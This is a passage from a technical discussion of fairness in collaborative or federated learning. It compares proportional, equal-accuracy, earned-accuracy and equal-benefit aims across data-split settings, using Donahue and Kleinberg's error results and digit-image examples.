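Donahue and Kleinberg also compare errors with a proportional standard, under which a participant with a fifth of another's data has five times the other's error. Errors would follow this standard if nobody shared anything. When the partner has 20 observations, the small participant has 30% as much data, so proportionality implies an error about 3.3 times its partner's. Its actual error is slightly lower, at 3.2 times. When the partner has 40 observations, the small participant does slightly worse than proportionality implies, but both participants would then do better alone. In general, if nobody in the group would do better alone, a smaller participant's error is never higher than proportionality implies.

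With personal models, the result holds without that condition, as long as each participant gets the mixture of estimates that suits it best. For two participants with 6 and 40 observations, their formula gives errors of 0.96 and 0.23, both clearly lower than each would get alone. The first error is 4.1 times the second, although the second participant has 6.7 times as much data. Personal mixtures make collaboration worthwhile for both participants, where one shared estimate would not.

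These results apply to mean estimation, and to linear regression when participants have many more samples than the model has parameters. They account for the number of samples each participant has, but not for what the samples contain. Under these results, two participants with 600 images each would have the same expected error, even if one had only images of the digit 4 and the other had images of all ten digits.

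### Which aim fits which setting?

Under a uniform split (UNI), one shared model meets all three aims, apart from chance differences. Participants contribute about the same and would reach the same accuracy training alone, so giving them equal accuracy also gives them what they have earned and benefits them equally.

Under POW, one shared model still gives participants equal accuracy. In Donahue and Kleinberg's formula, σ² = 0 when the data come from a common pool, so every participant's error is μ/N. Earned accuracy requires the server to give smaller participants worse models. Surprisingly, so does equal benefit. Suppose that the largest participant reaches 92% alone, the smallest reaches 84%, and the shared model reaches 95%. The smallest then gains 11 points and the largest 3. To equalize the gains without a better shared model, the server would have to hold the smallest participant to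 87%, although it could just as easily provide the 95% model. EAGLE wouldn't do this. Apart from chance, the shared model's loss is the same for everyone, so changing the model can't alter the differences between the gaps.

Adding the same amount to every participant's accuracy does not change the fairness correlation, so equal benefit on a common test counts as perfect collaborative fairness. When participants are tested on their own data, equal benefit is no longer the same as earned accuracy, because a high standalone accuracy may only mean that the data are easy.

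Under CLA, the best aim depends on which data the participant will meet. A participant that has only fours but will later see all ten digits needs the others' knowledge most, and earned accuracy would give it the worst model. Equal accuracy on the common test is a better aim for this participant. Any shared model achieves that automatically, so the practical task is to make the model accurate on every digit. A participant that will only ever see fours has nothing to gain from joining. Equal benefit would limit how much the shared model harms it, but a personal model would serve it better.

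Equal accuracy, or priority for the worst served, seems the natural choice when one organisation is responsible for all the users, as with a hospital network or a phone company, because the users are not competing and did not choose how much data to supply. Earned accuracy is easiest to justify among competitors who can decide how much data to collect and would otherwise contribute less. Even then, the operator needs evidence that giving low contributors weaker models leads participants to contribute more data. Equal benefit suits independent institutions whose data differ in difficulty, if they have enough data to estimate the accuracy they could reach alone. These institutions can leave, so the operator should first check that the shared model is better for each of them than training alone, and only then try to even out the gains.
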